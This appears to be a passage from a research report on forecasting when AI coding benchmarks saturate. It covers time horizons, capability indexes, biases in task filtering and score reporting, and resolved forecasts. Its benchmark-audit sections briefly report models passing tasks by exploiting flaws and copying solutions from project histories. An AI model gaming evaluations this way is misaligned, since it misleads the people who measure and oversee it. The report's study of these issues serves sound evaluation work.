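The human times are the weakest part of this method because they depend heavily on who does the work. When METR had people fix issues in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. That difference equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months of progress in AI. METR's time horizons are based on people who are new to the task, while the estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code.

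Mixing the two gives wrong predictions. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours. With a median task of 19 minutes and a combined spread of 3, the formula predicts a score of 91% on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scored 80.9%. If an engineer new to the code needed five times as long for each task, the prediction would drop to 71%. Faulty tasks probably also account for some of the gap between 91% and 80.9%.

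The method also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the relation between human time and difficulty take any smooth shape. Difficulty for AI models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. More than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified take less than 30 minutes by the annotators' estimates, so their lengths are probably of little use for predicting which ones a model will pass. The assumption is safer for newer benchmarks with tasks that take several hours.

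Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to 1.2 doublings or about five months of growth.

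This matters most before a benchmark has any scores. Suppose a team plans a benchmark with a median task of 48 hours and a combined spread of 2.5, and the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours. The model is two doublings short and should score about 21%. Scores should reach 50% after nine months and 90% after 22 months. If the time horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the first score could be anywhere from 10% to 37%, and both dates move by five months. Once the benchmark has its first real score, the forecaster can start from that score and take only the doubling time from METR, which removes most of this error.

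### METR's shortage of hard tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can only measure it with tasks that models still fail. In January 2026, METR said that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks it had could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR reports that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 15 months of progress at the recent rate. Only 19 of the tasks would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra notes that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The human times for many of the longest tasks are also guesses rather than measurements.

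The problem persisted in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. If METR can't measure the newest models well, it can't update the doubling time well either, and forecasts will increasingly depend on an older trend.

This is less of a problem for the ECI because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate. But the index is still limited by the hardest benchmarks available, whose difficulty is the least certain.

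### Choosing between the three

| | Elo ratings | Epoch Capabilities Index | Task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on the benchmark | Scores of several rated models | Scores of several indexed models, preferably between 10% and 90% | Human times for a sample of tasks |
| Earliest use | After the first round of results | After the first round of results | Before any model attempts the tasks |
| Trend in ability | Ratings of leading models over time | 14 points a year | One doubling every 4.3 months |
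| Main weakness | Ratings depend on the other models and on voters' taste | Coding specialists do better than their index suggests | Human times vary severalfold with the person |

Task lengths suit a team that is still designing its benchmark. They are expensive to measure if people have to do the tasks, and rough if experts only estimate the times. After release, the ECI is usually the easiest choice, because Epoch AI publishes values for well over a hundred models and a forecaster only needs to look up the models that have scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI value only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and Elo ratings are a fallback for models without one.

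Forecasters have to allow for faulty tasks whichever measure they use, because all three S-curves run up to 100% and faulty tasks can put that score out of reach. If the ceiling is 95%, a score of 90% is 94.7% of the maximum. Under the ECI formula, going from 50% to 90% then takes about a quarter longer than it would with a ceiling of 100%.

Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems because their inputs overlap. When the ECI was launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which matches METR's own figure. But Epoch AI lists METR's time horizons among the index's inputs, and both measures draw on many of the same models. A forecast from the benchmark's own record scores is a more independent check, at least once there are five or six such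 scores.

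## Correcting for which benchmarks and scores get recorded

Every forecast of a benchmark's remaining useful life relies on records that other people compile. Benchmark builders decide which tasks to keep, laboratories decide which scores to publish, and trackers decide which benchmarks to follow. These choices can make benchmarks look shorter-lived or longer-lived than they are, and a forecaster who knows the direction of the error can often correct for at least part of it.

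### Tasks kept because models failed them

Builders who want a hard benchmark often run current models on candidate tasks and keep the ones the models fail. This selects for bad luck as well as difficulty. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks, and the builders keep only those it fails four times in a row. Since 0.8⁴ = 0.41, about 410 tasks remain, and the model's score on them in the filtering runs is 0%. It still has a 20% chance on each task, so it would score about 20% on a rerun. A score history that starts with the filtering runs would therefore show a 20-point gain even though the model hadn't changed.

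Real tasks vary in difficulty, which usually makes the rebound smaller. If p is the model's chance of solving a task, and builders keep the tasks it fails m times, its expected score on a rerun is

mean of p(1 − p)^m / mean of (1 − p)^m

Both means cover all the candidate tasks. Suppose the model can never solve half of the candidates and has a 40% chance on each of the others. Its average is still 20%, but its expected rerun score on the tasks it has failed four times is only 4.6%, because it can never solve most of them.

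Filtering can make a benchmark's life look too short, even if scores rebound only moderately on a fresh run. Suppose a model's recorded score after filtering is 5%, a fresh run gives 20%, and a newer model scores 35% six months later. With a ceiling of 100%, a logit line through 5% and 35% reaches 90% about seven months after the newer model's score, while a line through 20% and 35% takes 22 months.

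Filtering rules for coding benchmarks differ in how much they depend on luck. According to Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, BigCodeBench-Hard "keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve", among other criteria, which left 148 of 1,140 programming tasks. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, describe 26 long engineering tasks, eight of them in software. They rejected a task if a leading model, averaged across three tries, closed at least two-thirds of the gap between the starting solution's score and the estimated best achievable score. Roughly 400 tasks had passed the automated checks. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains the benchmark's low scores. Terminal-Bench's rule for removing saturated tasks depends less on luck, because it removes a task only if all the latest models solve it five times out of five.

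### Models that helped choose the tasks

Using models to filter a benchmark's tasks lowers those models' scores more than other models' scores. On BigCodeBench, Li simulated panels of models that voted on which tasks to keep. With eight models on the panel, a member scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had voted in its place. The drop was 0.39 points with 96 models. About a third of the drop remained when Li scored the same models' answers to a different prompt format, which were not used in the vote.

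Models related to those on the panel also score slightly lower. When half of an eight-model panel came from one model line, other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower, relative to comparable models, than they did with a more varied panel. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), an older study of language tests, found that a model never rose in the rankings when it shared a pretrained base with the model used for filtering.

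OWE-Bench could mislead a forecaster in this way. Its builders used four models to judge difficulty, including Claude Fable 5.1, which later scored 29.1%. Claude Fable 5.2, which was not among the four, scored 54.6%, the highest of any model. Part of this 25-point jump may come from the filter. Li's results suggest a penalty of about three points for a panel of four when the scored runs are separate from the runs used to judge difficulty, as they are here. Most of the jump is therefore probably real progress, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks and rules differ.

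A forecaster can detect the bias by comparing a model's filtering runs with fresh runs on the same tasks. To correct for it, the forecaster can start the history with fresh runs and, where possible, estimate the slope only from models that were not used for filtering and are not from the same model lines as those that were. Excluding those models requires benchmark builders to name the ones they used. The bias seems to affect rankings less than forecast dates. Li found no clear rank reversals between BigCodeBench-Hard and the full benchmark, and about as many changes of order as in random subsets of the same size.

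### Faulty tasks that survive the filter

Broken tasks pass a difficulty filter easily because no model can solve them. Suppose 5% of candidate tasks are broken and a model solves 90% of the sound ones. If the builders keep only the tasks the model fails, they keep all the broken tasks (5% of the candidates) and a tenth of the sound ones (9.5% of the candidates), so more than a third of the benchmark is broken.

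*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that no model had solved legitimately. The reference solution was broken in 14, eight were limited by the computing environment, and models could pass four only by exploiting a flaw. Another 21 had no confirmed solution. The paper counted the remaining 78 (62%) as candidates for real difficulty.

Builders can also create false difficulty by hand. A contributor to *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes task writers who start with a prompt that works and delete words until the model fails. The task then tests whether a model can guess the missing requirement. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering can also distort a benchmark's content by removing whole skills that the filtering model has already mastered, even if the job requires them.

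Broken tasks lower the highest achievable score, so a forecaster who assumes it is 100% will overestimate how long the benchmark can be used to distinguish between models. The remedy is to require a working solution for every unsolved task, preferably from someone who has seen only the instructions.

Audits can introduce the opposite bias. Dan and colleagues checked SWE-Bench Pro partly by looking for faults in tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed. Repairing or removing tasks after such a check helps the models whose failures prompted it, and Opus 5 later got the top score. The effect was probably small, because a separate check covered every task regardless of the results and engineers reviewed all the flags.

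### Benchmarks that people remember

The eight coding benchmarks used to estimate a median life of 15 months are fairly well known. Laboratories tune scaffolds for well-known benchmarks and train models on similar tasks. Public discussion also spreads the answers. Ganhotra cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that, on HumanEval and a similar test, found gaps of 32 to 62.5% between scores on the problems most like the training data and scores on those least like it. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier.

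A typical new benchmark gets much less attention. Only about half of the benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' collection had results from three or more dates. If scores rise more slowly on neglected benchmarks, a record of famous ones makes the typical benchmark's useful life look shorter than it is. The size of this effect is hard to measure because neglected benchmarks have few scores to compare.

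Other benchmarks are missing because models master them too quickly. Builders may never release a set of tasks that models master during its development, and a benchmark that saturates within weeks may never reach a tracker. Akhtar and colleagues included a benchmark from developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five of them, which favours benchmarks that stayed in use through several model releases. Leaving out the shortest-lived benchmarks makes the typical lifespan look longer than it is.

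Suppose ten benchmarks come out in one year and three reach 80% within four months. A tracker that adds only benchmarks still below 80% after six months will include just the other seven, so all of its benchmarks will have lasted at least six months, although only 70% of those released did. The Kaplan-Meier method can correct for this if the forecaster counts each benchmark as under observation only from the age at which it entered the record. The resulting estimate applies only to benchmarks that have already lasted six months and can't show how many failed earlier.

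A better remedy is to list every coding benchmark released in a given period, before checking which became popular, and follow them all. The forecaster can then estimate separately how likely a benchmark is to be adopted and how long it stays useful once adopted. For a benchmark that several laboratories already report, the record of well-known benchmarks is the right comparison and needs no correction for fame.

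### Scores that laboratories publish

Laboratories choose which results appear in an announcement. A comparison table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* covers nine benchmarks, with scores for Claude Opus 4.7 on seven and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six. One benchmark, Expert-SWE, is internal to OpenAI, and the table gives scores on it only for OpenAI models (73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4). Ganhotra notes that Anthropic similarly compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Outsiders can't check such results or use them to build a history of scores.

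A score may be missing because the laboratory withheld a poor result or because it never ran the test. If weak results are more likely to go unpublished, the published scores make a benchmark look easier than it is. This has little effect on the frontier score, which depends only on the best result. It matters more for methods that convert general ability into a benchmark score, because they also use weaker models' results, and they will then predict saturation too early.

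When laboratories stop reporting scores on a benchmark, its record stays flat while models continue to improve. A forecaster who mistakes this for a plateau will overestimate how long the benchmark will stay useful. Forecasts should treat scores after the last published result as unknown, not as unchanged.

A forecaster can check for selective reporting by making a table of major models and benchmarks and seeing whether the missing scores tend to follow weak results. Independent testing fills some of the gaps, but it is still scarce. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) found that developers had reported 99 of the 100 scores on one SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in June 2026. The other score, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, was independently confirmed.

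Independent scores need checks too. Before using its own plain scaffold on SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex to reproduce OpenAI's reported results. Without such a check, it is hard to tell selective reporting from a difference in setup. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex got 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, while OpenAI had announced 58.6%. That gap is probably too large to be explained by a lucky run alone.

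### The best of many noisy scores

The frontier score is too high on average even if laboratories publish everything, because it is the maximum of many noisy results. Suppose ten models each have a true pass rate of 80% and take a test of 500 tasks. If their errors are independent, the standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the ten scores is therefore about 2.7 points too high, so the record is near 83% even though no model's true score is above 80%.

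The bias grows slowly with the number of models. It is about 3.3 points with 20 equally good models and about 4.5 with 100. The real bias is smaller because all the models attempt the same tasks and so share some of their errors. If we count only the variation between repeated runs, for which Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten scores is 2.3 points too high. This falls to about one point if each laboratory reports an average of five runs.

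The line fitted to SWE-bench Verified rises about two points a month when the score is near 80%, so with an error of 2.7 points, the record would reach a given score only a little over a month before any model truly had that ability. Subtracting the bias makes sense when estimating ability, but it would make the forecast worse if the question resolves on the highest published score, because that score will contain the same bias.

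Choosing the leaders after seeing the scores can also make tied models look different. Among ten equal models, the best and fifth-best scores differ by about 1.4 standard deviations by chance alone. In Akhtar and colleagues' formula with α = 1, that gives R = 1 and S = 0.37, which counts as only moderate saturation. Paired tests that compare models task by task are safer. Li cites a study in which such tests could not distinguish any two adjacent submissions in the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified.

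Picking the best attempt on each task raises scores far more than picking the best overall run. On OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues ran every model eight times per task. Counting only the best of the eight attempts raised Claude Fable 5.2's score from 54.6% to 68.3%, and the seven strongest models gained between 13.7 and 18.3 points. Best-of-eight scores measure what repeated attempts can achieve when the grader picks the best one, so they do not belong in the same history as average scores.

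### New benchmarks with only low scores

When nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark, most of the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve, so the formula behind Epoch AI's index tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty and predict saturation too late.

Very different difficulties can fit these scores almost equally well. On a test of 100 tasks, predictions of 1% and 2% differ by one solved task. Using the slope estimated for SWE-bench Verified, 0.09 per ECI point, those predictions imply difficulties almost eight points apart, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate. A score of 0% is even less informative, since it sets no upper limit on the difficulty. Filtering adds to the problem by pushing the first scores below what a fresh run would give.

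A forecaster can estimate the size of the error from benchmarks that models have since mastered. For each one, the forecaster fits the difficulty using only the scores below 10%, then compares it with the difficulty fitted to the whole history. If the early estimates are usually too high by a similar amount, the forecaster can subtract that amount from the estimate for a new benchmark. Until there are enough mastered benchmarks to check this, it is better to use a wide range of difficulties and take the slope from similar benchmarks.

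### Retirements by interested parties

Laboratories that decide when a benchmark is no longer useful also compete on it. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July 2026 and released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day. In *GPT-5.6*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that Sol had scored 64.6% on the benchmark, compared with 80% for Claude Fable 5, and suggested that the lower score might help explain why OpenAI had criticized the benchmark. He offered no evidence of motive beyond the scores and the timing.

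The charge has some further support. OpenAI's models appear to have held the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro when the company recommended it in February. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, which covers the earlier retirement of SWE-bench Verified, also describes a possible strategic motive, since leaked answers can make rivals look better. But Anthropic took a 20-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro in April, and OpenAI did not withdraw its support until three months later.

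The evidence against the benchmark is strong whatever OpenAI's motive was. OpenAI reports that, for every flagged task, its reviewing engineers' most common verdict was something other than "not broken." The Decoder notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve had also complained about the benchmark's tests, although Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark.

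The most convincing evidence that SWE-Bench Pro had serious faults comes from Scale AI, which built the benchmark and had reason to defend it. Its researchers helped repair or remove about two-thirds of the tasks. On the repaired version, Dan and colleagues measured 95.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, still below Claude Fable 5.1's 99.1%. OpenAI was right about the faults, but a poor result may have influenced when it reported them.

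The dispute makes little difference to a forecaster in this case, because using the date of Artificial Analysis's decision instead of OpenAI's shortens the benchmark's recorded life by less than a month. Recording either date as the moment of saturation would be a larger error, and could make benchmarks' lives look too short. A laboratory that leads on a benchmark may also have reason to keep reporting it for too long.

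Benchmark makers have interests too. After Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, co-creator Ofir Press called the benchmark saturated but said that anyone below that score still had room to improve. Press also used the comment, posted in kmdupree's Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, to promote the team's newer benchmarks.

A company can also retire a benchmark against its own apparent interest. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, replaced its FrontierCode 1.1 in October 2026, when the best score was only 54.6%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on both versions. SWE-2, which appears to be Cognition's own model, fell from third place with 50.0% to last place with 23.9%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores grew from 7.6 to 21.6 points, which supports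 the company's case for the new version.

The best protection is to record who retired a benchmark, whether that organisation had a model competing on it, and what evidence it published. If an organisation without a competing model also retired the benchmark, its retirement date is better to use.

### Which biases partly cancel

Some of these biases have opposite effects. On a new benchmark, filtering makes a fitted curve too steep, so the curve gives a date that is too early. Low scores make the fitted difficulty too high, which makes the date from the ability-based method too late. Averaging the two dates may remove some of the error. In a record of how long past benchmarks lasted, the extra attention that famous benchmarks get partly offsets the absence of those that saturated before anyone tracked them. Missing weak scores can also offset the overestimated difficulty of a new benchmark.

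There is no reason to expect the opposing errors to be equal. Correcting only one of a pair can make a forecast worse, so a forecaster who can't measure the other error should widen the interval on that side.

| Bias | Estimated life | Remedy | Partly cancels with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders keep tasks that models failed | Too short | Start with fresh runs; fit the slope to models that did no filtering | Low scores on new benchmarks |
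| Broken tasks survive the filter | Too long | Require a working solution for each task; lower the ceiling | Filtering that steepens the curve |
| The record favours famous benchmarks | Too short for a typical new one | List benchmarks at release; forecast adoption separately | Missing early failures |
| Early failures are missing | Too long | Count each benchmark only from the age it entered the record | Focus on famous benchmarks |
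| Laboratories leave out weak scores | Too short in ability-based forecasts | Use independent runs of all major models | Low scores on new benchmarks |
| Laboratories stop reporting | Too long | End observation at the last score | Best of many noisy scores |
| The record is the best of many noisy scores | Too short, often by a month or two | Average repeated runs; skip the correction if the question uses published records | Laboratories that stop reporting |
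| A new benchmark has only low scores | Too long | Wait for scores above 10%; use a wide range of difficulties | Filtering; missing weak scores |
| An interested party retires a benchmark | Too short if counted as saturation | Record retirement separately; prefer a neutral party's date | Leaders that keep reporting it |

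## Checking past forecasts and allowing for changes in the trend

All three forecasting methods extend a past rate of progress, so a change in that rate can make them all wrong at once. Forecasts that have since resolved show how large the errors tend to be and what causes them. The table covers coding benchmarks and, for comparison, other tests. "Too low" means models did better than forecast.

| Forecast | Made | Interval | Result | Error |
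|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022: 12.7% | Aug–Sep 2021 | Result far out in the upper tail | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU, June 2022: 57.1% | Aug–Sep 2021 | Result far out in the upper tail | About 68% | About 11 points too low |
| MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | Jul 2022 | Result at the 41st percentile | 69.6% | Slightly too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025: 88% | Around the start of 2025 | 87% of 80% intervals held the result | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
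| Cybench, end of 2025: 62% | Around the start of 2025 | 70% of 80% intervals held the result | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld, end of 2025: 60% | Around the start of 2025 | 86% of 80% intervals held the result | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025: 40% | Around the start of 2025 | 77% of 80% intervals held the result | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025: 85% (AI 2027) | Apr 2025 | None | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
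| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90%: 7 January 2026 (Metaculus) | As of Sep 2025 | None shown | 7 April 2026 | Three months too early |

### The 2025 survey

The four forecasts for the end of 2025 are medians from AI Digest's survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI analysed. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A 2026 edition of the survey can't be scored until the year is over.

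Some respondents explained their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified by arguing that coding suits models trained to reason at length, that laboratories tune their models for this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the score didn't end the year closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks had capped scores at 80%, partly because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run, though no single model had solved that many. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% in April 2026 supports that doubt.

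Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Respondents tended to stress its difficulty without extrapolating from its past scores. Many also expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny, but the laboratories published them.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across these four benchmarks and RE-Bench, 557 of the 684 valid ranges (81%) contained it. The ranges were very well calibrated on average, but the share containing the result varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Only about two in five respondents gave a valid range on each question, and they may have been the more careful ones.

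### Do the errors lean one way?

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 were all too high, including the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues predicted for January 2026. These four forecasts share much of the same evidence, so their errors are not independent. Forecasts for the other benchmarks were mostly too low. In the contest that produced the 2022 forecasts, models also did somewhat worse than expected on a fourth test, of robustness to deliberately altered images.

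Converting the survey's scores to logits makes the benchmarks easier to compare. This table uses a ceiling of 100% and the latest scores respondents had when they made their forecasts.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Expected rise in logit | Actual rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Cybench | 35% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

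The median forecasts implied almost the same progress on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but models made half that much on one and twice that much on the other. Across the four benchmarks, the logit rose by an average of 1.38, compared with an expected 1.11. The crowd predicted the overall pace fairly well but predicted the differences between benchmarks poorly, so a forecaster shouldn't correct for past errors by shifting every date by the same amount.

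Crowds can also overreact to a single result. OpenAI's o3 raised the best announced score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, before that announcement the survey's median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was around 10% above.

Records of resolved forecasts contain the least evidence about long-range errors. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, some with horizons of more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had resolved unambiguously. Short-range questions resolve first, so the early record probably overstates how well forecasters predict several years ahead.

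### A wrong date or a wrong curve

It helps to check when the record reached the forecast score, because an error in percentage points doesn't show what went wrong. The record on SWE-bench Verified passed 88% on 7 April 2026, so the survey's forecast was just over three months early, much like the Metaculus estimate. AI 2027's forecast of 85% was about nine months early.

The survey overshot because it started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3 about four months before releasing the model. Two months after that announcement, the best released model in the record was still at 62.3%. The survey's median implied a rise of 0.09 logits a month, slower than the 0.13 of the line fitted to the benchmark's history. AI 2027 started from a similar score, but its curve was too steep. It forecast 85% within about three months, a rise of 0.26 logits a month, which was twice the fitted rate.

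Yet the same team forecast general progress accurately. AI Futures Project reports that METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that models complete four times out of five, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory in its timelines model. The team misjudged how quickly general progress would raise the benchmark score it had forecast.

The MATH forecast is the clearest case of a wrong curve. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, describes a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best score on it for four successive Junes. The best score was 6.9% at the start, and the forecasters expected it to pass 50% by June 2025, but it did so three years earlier.

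Chance made the 2022 error look even larger. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the table would show the 12.7% forecast as modestly too high, though the forecasters' curve would have been just as wrong.

The forecasting platform limited how wide some distributions could be, but this doesn't excuse the miss. Steinhardt also paid an experienced forecasting group that worked without this limit, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

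Forecasts improved once people had seen the jump. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his own 2023 forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Metaculus forecasts were similar. Generalist forecasters with strong records in other fields did worse than AI experts. In one tournament, the 95th percentile of their initial forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, partly because many had not seen the new result.

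### Three ways to extend a trend wrongly

The most damaging error is to assume a constant rate of progress when laboratories change how they train models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight possible curves on four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the test. On three measures, the most accurate fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

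A forecaster who missed this change and extended the ECI's old rate of 6 points a year from September 2024 would have expected 12 points of progress in two years, while the reasoning-model trend gave 28. The 16-point gap equals almost 14 months of progress at the new rate.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which is based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on WeirdML, a setting that laboratories haven't targeted in recent training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. Either way, a faster general trend doesn't guarantee faster progress on every benchmark.

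A second error is to mistake a plateau caused by faulty tasks for a slowdown in AI progress. The record on SWE-Bench Pro rose by less than a point between June and September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 44.5% to 64.8%, and the leading models now solve about 99% of the tasks on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Someone who lowered their estimate of general progress because of the original SWE-Bench Pro would have forecast saturation too late on other benchmarks. Forecasters can avoid this by checking whether newer models have also stalled on benchmarks with sounder tasks.

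The opposite mistake is to assume that a short period of fast progress will continue. METR's doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023, but 89 days if only models since 2024 are counted. At the faster pace, a benchmark that needs 3.2 doublings to go from 50% to 90% would take 9 months instead of 14. But the 89-day estimate is based on fewer models and is less stable. Before METR changed some of the tasks and the testing software, its estimate was 109 days.

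Past forecasts of time horizons have been both too fast and too slow. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonable arguments that time horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 2.3 hours, nearly two doublings short. METR's long-run trend, which doubles every seven months, was too slow, but by a smaller margin. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four leading models of 2025 reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than that trend predicted.

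A period of faster progress may also be a one-time gain. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the acceleration came from laboratories rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, until its scale caught up with that of earlier training stages. If so, the scale-up moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The latest score would already include that gain, so a forecaster should project from that score at the old, slower rate.

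### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

The dispute over whether AI progress will soon level off matters most for benchmarks expected to last more than a year. Kwa and colleagues at METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the horizon itself grows exponentially. The line explains 98% of the variation between record-setting models. They also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point, after which growth slows, was far in the future.

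Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 of METR's record-setting models and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's.

That comparison favours the S-curve because of how it measures error. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon, while METR minimised them in its logarithm. Suppose a curve estimates 150 minutes for a model whose horizon is 170 minutes, and 8 minutes for one whose horizon is 4 minutes. In minutes, the squared errors are 400 and 16, so the first counts 25 times as much. In logarithms, they are 0.016 and 0.48, so the second counts 30 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore mostly follows the few newest models, while a fit in logarithms gives more weight to the whole history. Ge and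 colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Their main argument uses a second formula, which treats a model's ability as the product of two technologies:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. "Base" is ability without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that don't have it. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. For a simplified version, the researchers prove that a product of staggered S-curves first grows exponentially, then levels off after the last inflection point. On this view, an exponential trend lasts only as long as new methods keep appearing.

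METR's data since then count against the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates around June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling should be about three and a half hours. METR's newer tasks raised o3's estimate by 29%, which would put the ceiling at about four and a half hours. But the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, starts at 5.3 hours.

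The two-part formula is harder to reject, because it matched METR's exponential until about July 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR still found exponential improvement in some abilities. GPT-6 Astra's ECI in September was also almost exactly on trend. These results show no sign of the predicted plateau, but they cover only a few months, and METR's measurements are least precise for the newest models.

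The exponential may also have a weakness. Fithian found that task difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so models may have moved through that range unusually quickly. If this explained the recent speed, growth should have slowed afterwards. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 174 days, and then to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 113 days. Growth was therefore faster beyond the easy range, although each rate is rough because it is calculated from only two models.

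Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and present their own model as an alternative, not a firm forecast. Still, we can't tell from past data whether another method as important as reasoning will arrive, so a forecast for a benchmark that should last two years needs some allowance for a slowdown. For a benchmark likely to saturate within six months, the choice between exponential growth and their model makes little difference.

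METR's November tasks also included work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful. Agentic coding benchmarks mostly measure work that can be checked automatically, where progress has been fastest.

### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words or pieces of code that come next. Pachocki (2026) proposed the loss as a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

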